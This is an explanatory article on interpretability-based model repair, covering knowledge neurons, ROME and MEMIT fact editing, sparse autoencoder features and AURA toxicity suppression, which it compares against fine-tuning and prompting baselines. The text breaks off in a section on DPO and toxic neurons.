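# Do neuron-level findings lead to better fixes for AI models?

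## What a neuron-level fix is, and what it has to beat

A neuron-level fix is a repair to a neural network based on a finding about particular units inside it. A language model may insult people, misstate a fact or switch to the wrong language. Researchers look for the small number of units that seem to produce the fault, then turn those units off, rewrite their weights or train only them. Developers can also try to fix the fault without knowing how the model works inside, by rewording its instructions or training it further on better examples. A neuron-level fix is worth having only if it achieves something these methods do not, or achieves the same result with fewer resources or less damage.

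The work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Amid doubts about the field's practical value, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that it be judged by the decisions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable when someone acts on it for a purpose outside interpretability and would not have acted that way otherwise. They place targeted repairs among the field's most actionable products but say these are not yet fully practical.

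### Neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, known as the residual stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. This lets researchers ask what one part contributed.

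Inside the MLP the sum goes down to single neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the block's output, leaving out constant terms, as

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Here x is the vector that enters the block. Neuron i has input weights kᵢ, and the product x · kᵢ measures how well x matches them. The function f is a simple nonlinear step, such as turning negative numbers into zero, and its result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector vᵢ by mᵢ and adds the result to the stream. Because vᵢ is fixed, only the activation varies with the input. Many recent models add a gate to the calculation of mᵢ, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but the block's output is still a weighted sum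 of output vectors.

A neuron's output vector directly affects how likely the model is to produce each word. The model holds a vector for each word it can produce. If the dot product of that vector with mᵢvᵢ is positive, the neuron makes the word more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Geva and colleagues give the example of a model with ten layers of 3,000 neurons each, and so 30,000 output vectors. Only a few of these get a high weight on any one token.

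A toy layer shows what happens when someone interferes. Give it three neurons and an output of two coordinates. Suppose that a high first coordinate makes an insult more likely and a high second coordinate makes the text more fluent. On a certain token, neuron A has activation 2 and output vector (3, 1), neuron B has 1 and (1, 2), and neuron C has 3 and (−1, 1). The contributions are (6, 2), (1, 2) and (−3, 3), so the layer writes (4, 7). Now change A alone:

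| What happens to neuron A | Activation | Contribution of A | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | (6, 2) | (4, 7) |
| Ablated (set to zero) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−2, 5) |
| Halved | 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 6) |
| Steered (held at −1) | −1 | (−3, −1) | (−5, 4) |

Some researchers ablate by setting a unit to its average instead of zero. If A's average activation is 0.5, the layer writes (−0.5, 5.5).

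Every change to A moves the output along the same line. Lowering the insult coordinate by three points also lowers fluency by one, and the strength of the intervention only determines how far the output moves. Subtracting the vector (6, 0) from the layer's output would work better on this token. It gives (−2, 7), which reduces insults as much as ablation does, with no loss of fluency. But a fixed subtraction applies to every token, including those where A is inactive and ablating it would change nothing. Both kinds of damage occur in real repairs.

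### Features

Real neurons also usually respond to several kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Ablating this one to suppress one of the four also disturbs the other three.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts then interfere, since one active concept looks like faint activity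 in others. This interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that a network with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it may not fully explain mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation why training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average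 loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

So a neuron may be the wrong unit to repair, and this is why researchers turned to features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. Bricken and colleagues write the activity as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is now the vector of activity under study, b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and fⱼ is how active that feature is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, learns the directions. One half computes the fⱼ from x, and the other half adds up the fⱼdⱼ to rebuild x. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises total feature activity, which leaves most features at zero on any given token. The dictionary of features is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the vector it describes, according to Zhang and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues leave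 open whether a model is really made of such features or whether they are a convenient description.

As in the toy layer, ablating feature j subtracts fⱼdⱼ. The "≈" is there because the autoencoder never rebuilds the activity exactly. To account for this, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) splits the activity into the rebuilt part and the leftover error. At every token, it holds one feature at a chosen value in the rebuilt part, adds the error back unchanged, and runs the later layers on the result. When a feature is pushed to about a hundred times its normal maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as the same token repeated.

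One simpler way to get a direction is to take a layer's average activity over examples that show the fault and subtract its average over examples that do not. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the fault from the layer's activity, and use its weights. Both methods give a dense direction without splitting the activity into features, but they need labelled examples, which an autoencoder does not. Templeton and colleagues see the main value of features as finding concepts that nobody thought to label. They acknowledge that the direct methods may work as well or better where labels are plentiful.

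### From a finding to a repair

Localisation is the search for the units (neurons or features) responsible for a fault. The quick way is to rank units by how active they are when the fault occurs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a highly active unit need not affect the output, since a later layer may cancel its contribution. Ablating units one at a time and watching the output gives much stronger evidence, but requires a separate run of the model for each unit.

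Once they have the units, researchers can use them in at least five ways.

- They can change the units while the model runs, by ablation, scaling or steering, as Anthropic did when it turned up a single feature to make *Golden Gate Claude*, a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge.
- They can edit or prune the weights. Replacing a neuron's output vector with zeros has the same effect as ablating it on every input, for good. Model editing uses finer changes to alter one fact or behaviour.
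- They can fine-tune only the selected units. Training then has two aims, to produce the new behaviour on some examples and to keep the old behaviour on others, and all weights outside the selection stay frozen.
- They can turn an internal signal into a training reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes on a model's activity to score its attempts at correcting itself. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) separates this from two older uses of such signals, detecting false statements after the model has made them and steering it while it writes.
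- They can trace the fault to bad training data. If a unit tied to the fault is also strongly active on certain training examples, those examples are candidates for removal or correction.

When the units supply a reward or guide a data search, the repair itself comes from ordinary training. A fair comparison then keeps the training the same and replaces only the units' role, for example by using a different judge of answers for the reward or a plain keyword search for the data.

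### The rivals

Orgad and colleagues ask that an interpretability method outperform prompting and fine-tuning. Those two baselines are not enough, because a repair can succeed for several reasons unrelated to finding the right units.

The easiest alternative to a neuron-level fix to try is a prompt. If adding one sentence of instruction removes the fault, the model could already behave well. An ablation with the same result fixes nothing that the prompt couldn't, although it may be more reliable when a user argues back.

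Ordinary fine-tuning tests how much the examples achieve by themselves. Researchers usually gathered inputs that bring out the fault and inputs that do not in order to find the units, and they could have trained on those inputs directly. A neuron-level fix may also spare other abilities merely because it changes little, wherever the change falls. Comparing it with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on to its weights, tests that possibility. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Many searches for units compare activity on such pairs, so DPO shows how much training on the pairs achieves without localisation.

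Data repair means correcting or removing the training examples that caused the fault, then retraining. Comparing a neuron-level fix with data repair guards against crediting the units for an improvement that came from better data. Comparing it with a dense direction, such as a difference of average activations, tests whether splitting a layer's activity into separate units helps. Neuron-level fixes and dense directions both read and change the model's internal activity, so if an autoencoder feature beats every prompt but only ties with a difference of averages, the gain came from access to that activity rather than from the autoencoder.

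A neuron-level fix also has to beat the same intervention, applied at the same strength to randomly chosen units from the same layer. Any large enough disturbance can make a model insult people less, if only because it writes less coherent text. Barez and colleagues recommend this control with random sets of matched size. Matching size alone may be too lenient, because ablating a neuron whose activation is already near zero does almost nothing. The random units should therefore also be about as active as the chosen ones. If a fix beats this control, the choice of units mattered, but the other comparisons are needed to tell whether the fix had to target units at all.

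### Five questions for every case

A fix that halves the rate of insults makes a large difference if the rate was 40 per cent, but very little if it was 0.4 per cent. The fix should be judged by its gain over the best rival, provided someone tuned that rival with equal care.

A fix can have side effects, which are losses in fluency, knowledge or unrelated behaviour. Barez and colleagues offer a measure called specificity, the change in the target behaviour divided by the sum of the changes in all the behaviours tested, including the target. A fix that moves the target by 30 points and two control behaviours by 5 each scores 30/40, or 0.75. The score covers only the behaviours the researchers chose to test, so damage to an untested ability does not lower it.

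A neuron-level fix may not hold on new inputs, because the units that stand out on one set of prompts may reflect the wording of those prompts. Researchers can test for this with paraphrases, other topics, other languages and longer conversations. They can also rerun the search from a different random start to see whether it finds the same units.

One test of a fix is whether it lasts. A runtime change works only as long as whoever runs the model keeps applying it, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. A weight edit is stored in the model itself, though later training may undo it. When someone removes part of a network, other parts can also compensate, which is called the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues list this effect among the reasons why a correct account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour.

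A neuron-level fix requires labelled examples, runs to locate the relevant parts of the model and, in some methods, an autoencoder, which researchers usually have to train separately for each layer. Templeton and colleagues judged that extracting every feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, the production model they studied, would take much more computing power than training the model had. Most of these methods also need access to the model's weights and internal activity, so a customer who can reach a closed model only through its maker's service can use only prompting and whatever fine-tuning the maker offers.

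In this literature, "at scale" can mean either that the model is large or that many faults are fixed at once. A large model has more layers and units to search, and a method that worked on a small network may fail or require too much computation. When many faults are fixed at once, repairs to the same layer draw on the same neurons, and their side effects can add up. Losing a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy is negligible for one corrected fact but ruinous if it recurs with each of five hundred. Steering one concept in a production model is evidence only about model size, while correcting thousands of facts in a small model is evidence about fixing many faults.

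## Correcting facts at the place where they seem to be stored

Wrong or outdated facts are convenient for testing neuron-level repair because the fault is easy to state, nobody disputes the right answer, and it is simple to check whether an edit has damaged neighbouring facts. From 2021 on, several groups worked from the idea that a language model stores each fact in a small part of its MLP blocks, which an editor could find and rewrite. Their first results looked excellent, but harder tests have since produced much weaker ones. Plain fine-tuning, which the early comparisons treated as a weak baseline, now matches these editing methods and has beaten them in several tests.

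### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for single neurons that express single facts. They used BERT, a small model that fills in blanks in sentences and has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they scored every neuron on each of about nine differently worded prompts. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored high on most of the prompts, which should exclude neurons that react only to particular wording. This left about four neurons per fact.

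Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. But a relative fall of 29 per cent takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so the same word may well remain the most likely.

To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues rewrote the output vector of each chosen neuron. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in only 34.4 per cent of cases, but the same edit to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, so the choice of neurons mattered. The experiment had no fine-tuning baseline, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

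### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) moved from single neurons to whole layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), builds on a search called causal tracing, which uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal state at every token and layer.
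2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state matters.

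Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every token and layer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from MLP blocks in the middle layers. They concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

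ROME then edits one of these middle layers. If k is the list of the layer's neuron activations and W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, the MLP block's output is Wk. ROME treats W as a key-value store, in which k is a key that stands for the subject and Wk is the value it retrieves.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first needs the key. It is the average of the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle", taken over 50 texts with random openings. This average is k\*. The editor then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The last step changes the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

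Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The researchers estimated the matrix C from Wikipedia text. It records which neurons tend to be active, and which are active together, on ordinary input. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the formula achieves this with the smallest possible disturbance to the layer's other outputs, measured by squared error.

An example with two neurons shows how this works. Let the first output coordinate favour Seattle and the second Paris. On "Space Needle", neuron A has activation 2 and output vector (1.5, 0), and neuron B has activation 1 and output vector (1, 0), so the layer outputs (4, 0). We want (0, 4). Suppose that A is often active on other text and B rarely, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), its product with k\* is 2, and Λ is (−4, 4)/2 = (−2, 2). Neuron A's output vector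 changes by (−1, 1) and neuron B's by (−2, 2), which gives the wanted output. Neuron B takes the larger change, although it is less active on this subject, because changing it affects other text less. Other text is only partly protected, since a subject that activates A alone, at 2, now has its output shifted by (−2, 2).

ROME is only loosely a neuron-level fix, because it locates a layer and a token and may then alter every neuron in that layer.

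To test editing methods, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives their results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, in per cent. An edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one.

| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
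| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Same, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely improved on leaving the model unedited. Fine-tuning inserted the new fact but either damaged similar facts or failed to carry over to new wordings. Only ROME avoided both problems. The comparison favoured ROME somewhat, because its search for v\* used the statement with many random openings, while fine-tuning used the statement alone. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from capped fine-tuning, and tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact but less fluent. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models hold facts, and said it was not meant for large-scale practical use.

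### Thousands of edits at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, the same group's successor method for editing many facts at once. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to any one layer should do less harm. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT calculates what the model's state at layer 8 should be and how far the current state is from that target. It changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, measures the gap again, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which closes the rest.

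Within a layer, MEMIT inserts all the facts together:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes in output that those facts need. C₀ stands for the keys already in use, multiplied by a weight that the editor sets. A larger weight protects old knowledge better but makes the new facts less exact. ROME stores its one new value exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors in all of its new values.

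When MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it succeeded on 98.9 per cent of them and on 88.6 per cent of paraphrases. Correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, succeeded only about half the time. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99.4 per cent of the edits, but the model could no longer write coherent text. These results made a strong case for editing, although MEMIT took more than seven hours and fine-tuning about half an hour.

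### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

ROME and MEMIT seemed to show that an editor can decide where to change a fact by finding where it is stored. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there generalised best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link fact by fact. If a fact's location matters, a fact that tracing places in layer 17 should be easier to change by editing layer 17 than a fact that tracing places in layer 5.

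The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved, then compared that score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing still worked on them.

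The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Much of the variation probably comes from the last layer, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every other layer tested.

Hase and colleagues then tested whether tracing helped more with other editing methods, namely MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, or with other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. It helped most when the task copied the tracing set-up by adding noise to the subject's name, but that task has little practical use.

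Their explanation is that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. A fact could then be changed at a layer other than the one where it is stored. They still see some value in tracing, which helped identify the last token of the subject's name as a place to edit, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. But tracing didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

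In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what single neurons store. They applied Dai and colleagues' search method to grammar, where right and wrong are clearer than for invented facts. In BERT, it found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those", about as clearly as it finds neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words much less likely, but editing such neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues took these results as a sign that the neurons track which words occur together, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

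ROME changed the answers it targeted, but the changes often did not carry over to related statements. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Across larger sets of such tests, edits carried over to synonyms in 52 to 58 per cent of cases and to the reversed statement in 24 to 34 per cent. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, had already warned that the two directions of a fact need separate edits.

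Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a mechanism better may not show how to change behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree with them about the tracing results, but argue that the understanding was incomplete because it did not extend beyond the MLP blocks, and that a fuller account of the whole circuit should give better control.

### What happens in realistic use

Until 2025, papers on most editing methods reported success rates near 100 per cent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models answer ordinary questions correctly. They took 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three well-known question sets and edited in the correct answers to those a model had got wrong. When they made one edit at a time to Llama 2 7B, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent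 in the usual tests.

The usual tests overstated how well edits worked. For example, Grete Stern's husband was Horacio Coppola, and a standard test of this fact supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model continues with "Coppola". It also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors that follow. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one by one for Llama 3 8B edited with ROME. The score fell only from 98.5 to 96.7 per cent when the model had to produce every word itself, and then to 95.4 per cent under a stricter judge of correctness. It fell to 47.8 per cent when the model also had to decide when to stop. Often the model gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false.

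So a good part of the drop comes from models that have learned the new fact but can't finish the sentence. Users would still notice this defect, but it affected fine-tuning even more, with its score falling from 100 to 20.2 per cent in the same test. The average of 38.5 per cent also includes two methods that store edits in added modules and did very badly. For a single correction, ROME by itself did roughly as well as fine-tuning, reaching between 55 and 69 per cent, depending on the model, against 56 to 61 for fine-tuning.

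Repeated edits did far more damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already tested ROME and MEMIT on long series of single edits to GPT-J and found that unedited facts kept drifting. In the realistic test, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly after 1,000 consecutive edits. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5 per cent but was hardly a usable repair either, because it scored between 0.4 and 20.4 per cent on unrelated questions, where 100 per cent would mean no disturbance.

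*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this damage by restricting the direction of each change. The columns of K₀ are the keys of the knowledge to preserve, and the method permits only changes Δ to the layer's weights W for which ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output on those keys stays the same. This guarantee covers only keys that K₀ represents.

### Fine-tuning with the usual recipe

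Five of the researchers behind the realistic test then looked at why fine-tuning did so badly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that editing studies had trained the model on one fact until it memorised it, then moved on to the next without returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole set several times, in small mixed batches. With 1,000 facts in Mistral 7B, repeated passes alone raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 41.1 to 100 per cent. In further tests, mixed batches greatly reduced the harm to general abilities.

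They also tried training at 160 places in Llama 3 8B, five in each of its 32 layers. Almost every place gave near-perfect success, which fits the finding of Hase and colleagues and extends it to attention blocks, but the side effects differed. Training early layers carried over better to paraphrases, while training late layers did less harm to general abilities. Training the whole model worked poorly. Restricting training to part of the model therefore helps, but the researchers found the best place by trying them all, not by tracing facts.

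The next table shows results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a standard question set. The models had to produce their answers unaided. "Ability" is average accuracy on five general tests, and all numbers are percentages.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: success | Ability | Mistral 7B: success | Ability | Qwen2.5 7B: success | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
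| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning, usual recipe | 99.0 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 |

AlphaEdit protected Llama well but severely damaged the other two models. Fine-tuning was stable on all three and took less than half a second per edit, compared with about ten seconds for the two editors. Yang and colleagues had used questions from ZsRE to choose where to train, which may have helped fine-tuning a little, but it also had the highest success rate on the two other question sets. They then made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion parameters. The edits had a 99.8 per cent success rate, and the model's ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

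Fine-tuning is weaker when the wording changes. In the 72-billion-parameter model, only 57.6 per cent of the edits held under paraphrase. On CounterFact, which tests each statement with irrelevant text in front of it, MEMIT beat fine-tuning on Llama 3 by 48.5 to 33.2 per cent. MEMIT uses random openings when it computes its edits, while the fine-tuning data had presented each fact in only one form. Adding varied examples to that data closed the gap. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had earlier reported that fine-tuning with two small changes could match or beat specialised editors on large sets of facts.

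A serious objection to the comparison is that fine-tuning could revisit all 3,000 facts repeatedly, while the editing methods had to handle each one as it came. Yang and colleagues answer that corrections seldom arrive one by one in practice, and that retraining on the whole list whenever a new one comes in takes few resources. This is reasonable for a company that maintains its own model. Even so, the table compares two ways of handling a list of facts as much as two ways of changing weights.

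### The editors' replies

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. Both methods fail after about 2,000 successive edits, but the model still works after 10,000 if the editor inserts all the facts together. Liu and colleagues argue that the failure comes from the way editors add one change to another, and they show how to avoid it without keeping every old edit.

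Let W₀ be the original weights, kᵢ the key of the i-th fact, and rᵢ the gap between the value it needs and the value that the original weights give. The best weights after j edits are

Wⱼ = W₀ + BA⁻¹, with A = λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kⱼkⱼᵀ) + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rⱼkⱼᵀ).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance new facts against old knowledge. Each new fact adds one term to each sum, so keeping running totals gives the same weights as one large batch. Earlier editing methods measured each gap against weights they had already changed, and the changes piled up. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case size of the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods like MEMIT, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that take past edits into account. With their update, the worst-case size doesn't grow with the number of edits. Rounding errors can still build up in practice.

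This rebuts the claim that editing must collapse under a long series of corrections. It doesn't show that editing beats fine-tuning, because the new method can at best match a batch edit, and in the realistic 2025 test MEMIT scored below 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B even when it inserted 1,000 facts in one batch.

Another reply is that editing methods have been changing the wrong units. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all rewrite whole layers. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead trace each fact through sparse features. They find these features with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP block does. They report that models from three families kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics through 3,000 successive edits, while existing methods gradually broke down. This is the best evidence so far that editing smaller units helps correct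 facts. However, fine-tuning with the usual recipe had already preserved general ability through the same number of edits, without searching for features.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative to editing a model is to state the new fact in the prompt. None of the comparisons for ROME, MEMIT, the realistic test or the revised fine-tuning included this method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that methods that supply outside information may answer questions better, but they tested only changes to the model itself. It is therefore still unclear how close a sentence in the prompt would come to matching an editor's success.

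Putting corrections in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so even thousands of them can't damage the model. But the system has to find the right correction for each question, and the model has to use it instead of the answer it learned in training. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) presents LightEdit, a method that handles both steps. A selector retrieves the corrections relevant to the question, and the method then lowers the probability of the old answer as the model writes its reply.

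## Turning down neurons linked to toxic language

Toxic language takes many forms and can follow almost any prompt, so researchers can't check a repair against one right answer, as they can with a wrong fact. Instead, they measure how often the model produces toxic text. They have it continue a large number of prompts, often from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the continuations. To look for side effects, they usually measure the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

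### Shrinking each neuron by how well it detects toxicity

The best-known neuron-level method is AURA, which Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Whispering Experts*. It treats every neuron in the MLP blocks as a possible detector of toxic text. The researchers gave the model 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments and recorded each neuron's strongest response to each comment. From these they calculated the neuron's AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic comment draws a stronger response than a random harmless one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AURA then multiplies the neuron's response by

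1 − Gini, where Gini = 2 × (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 has a Gini score of 0.6, so its factor is 0.4 and a response of 5 shrinks to 2. A weak detector with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, while a perfect detector's response drops to zero. Neurons at 0.5 or below don't change. The scores determine how many neurons change and how strongly, so nobody has to choose. Because the factor applies before the neuron's nonlinear step, an editor can build it into the model permanently by shrinking the neuron's input weights, which doesn't slow the model down.

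An alternative is to set the best detectors to zero. The table compares the two methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues tried different numbers of neurons on each model and kept the least toxic result among those that raised perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity, untreated | After zeroing | After AURA | Perplexity change, zeroing | Perplexity change, AURA |
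|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| MPT | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

AURA more than halved Mistral's toxicity, and the model's average score on five common-sense tests stayed at 57.2 per cent. But much of the toxicity remained on prompts that were already toxic, where the toxicity score fell only from 0.738 to 0.486.

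Zeroing neurons beat AURA on both toxicity and perplexity in Mistral. In Llama 2 it also removed more toxicity, but it lowered scores on the common-sense tests by about four points. It hardly worked on the other two models, and its results depend heavily on how many neurons are zeroed. In MPT, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons made both toxicity and perplexity worse, and zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity past 1,000. Halving the outputs of a well-chosen number of neurons reduced toxicity in MPT more than either method, by 2.3-fold compared with 1.8-fold for AURA, though it raised perplexity by 0.92 compared with AURA's 0.34. Other methods can therefore reduce toxicity more than AURA, but AURA works reasonably well on every model without tuning.

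Suau and colleagues also halved the outputs of randomly chosen neurons in MPT, in five separate draws. Perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of neurons mattered. This is a good control because the rise in perplexity shows that the random neurons weren't simply inactive.

In Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions, prompts that asked for harmless text reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and the same prompts combined with AURA reduced it by a factor of 2.35. Prompts that asked for toxic text raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58, and adding AURA brought it down to somewhat below the untreated model's level on average. AURA failed against a few prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, perhaps because the comments used to find the neurons contained little unethical or foolish text.

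On this evidence, a neuron-level fix did something prompting could not, at least on a 2023 model. The evidence comparing it with training is much weaker. The main trained alternative was DExperts, which steers a model using two smaller fine-tuned models and works only with GPT-2. DExperts lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity from 0.382 to 0.321, while AURA lowered it to 0.289. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the 2,500 comments AURA used.

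### Does preference training quiet a few toxic neurons?

Preference training with DPO also makes a model less toxic. If it did so by turning down a few toxic neurons, someone could turn them down directly and skip the training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave this kind of explanation for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each.

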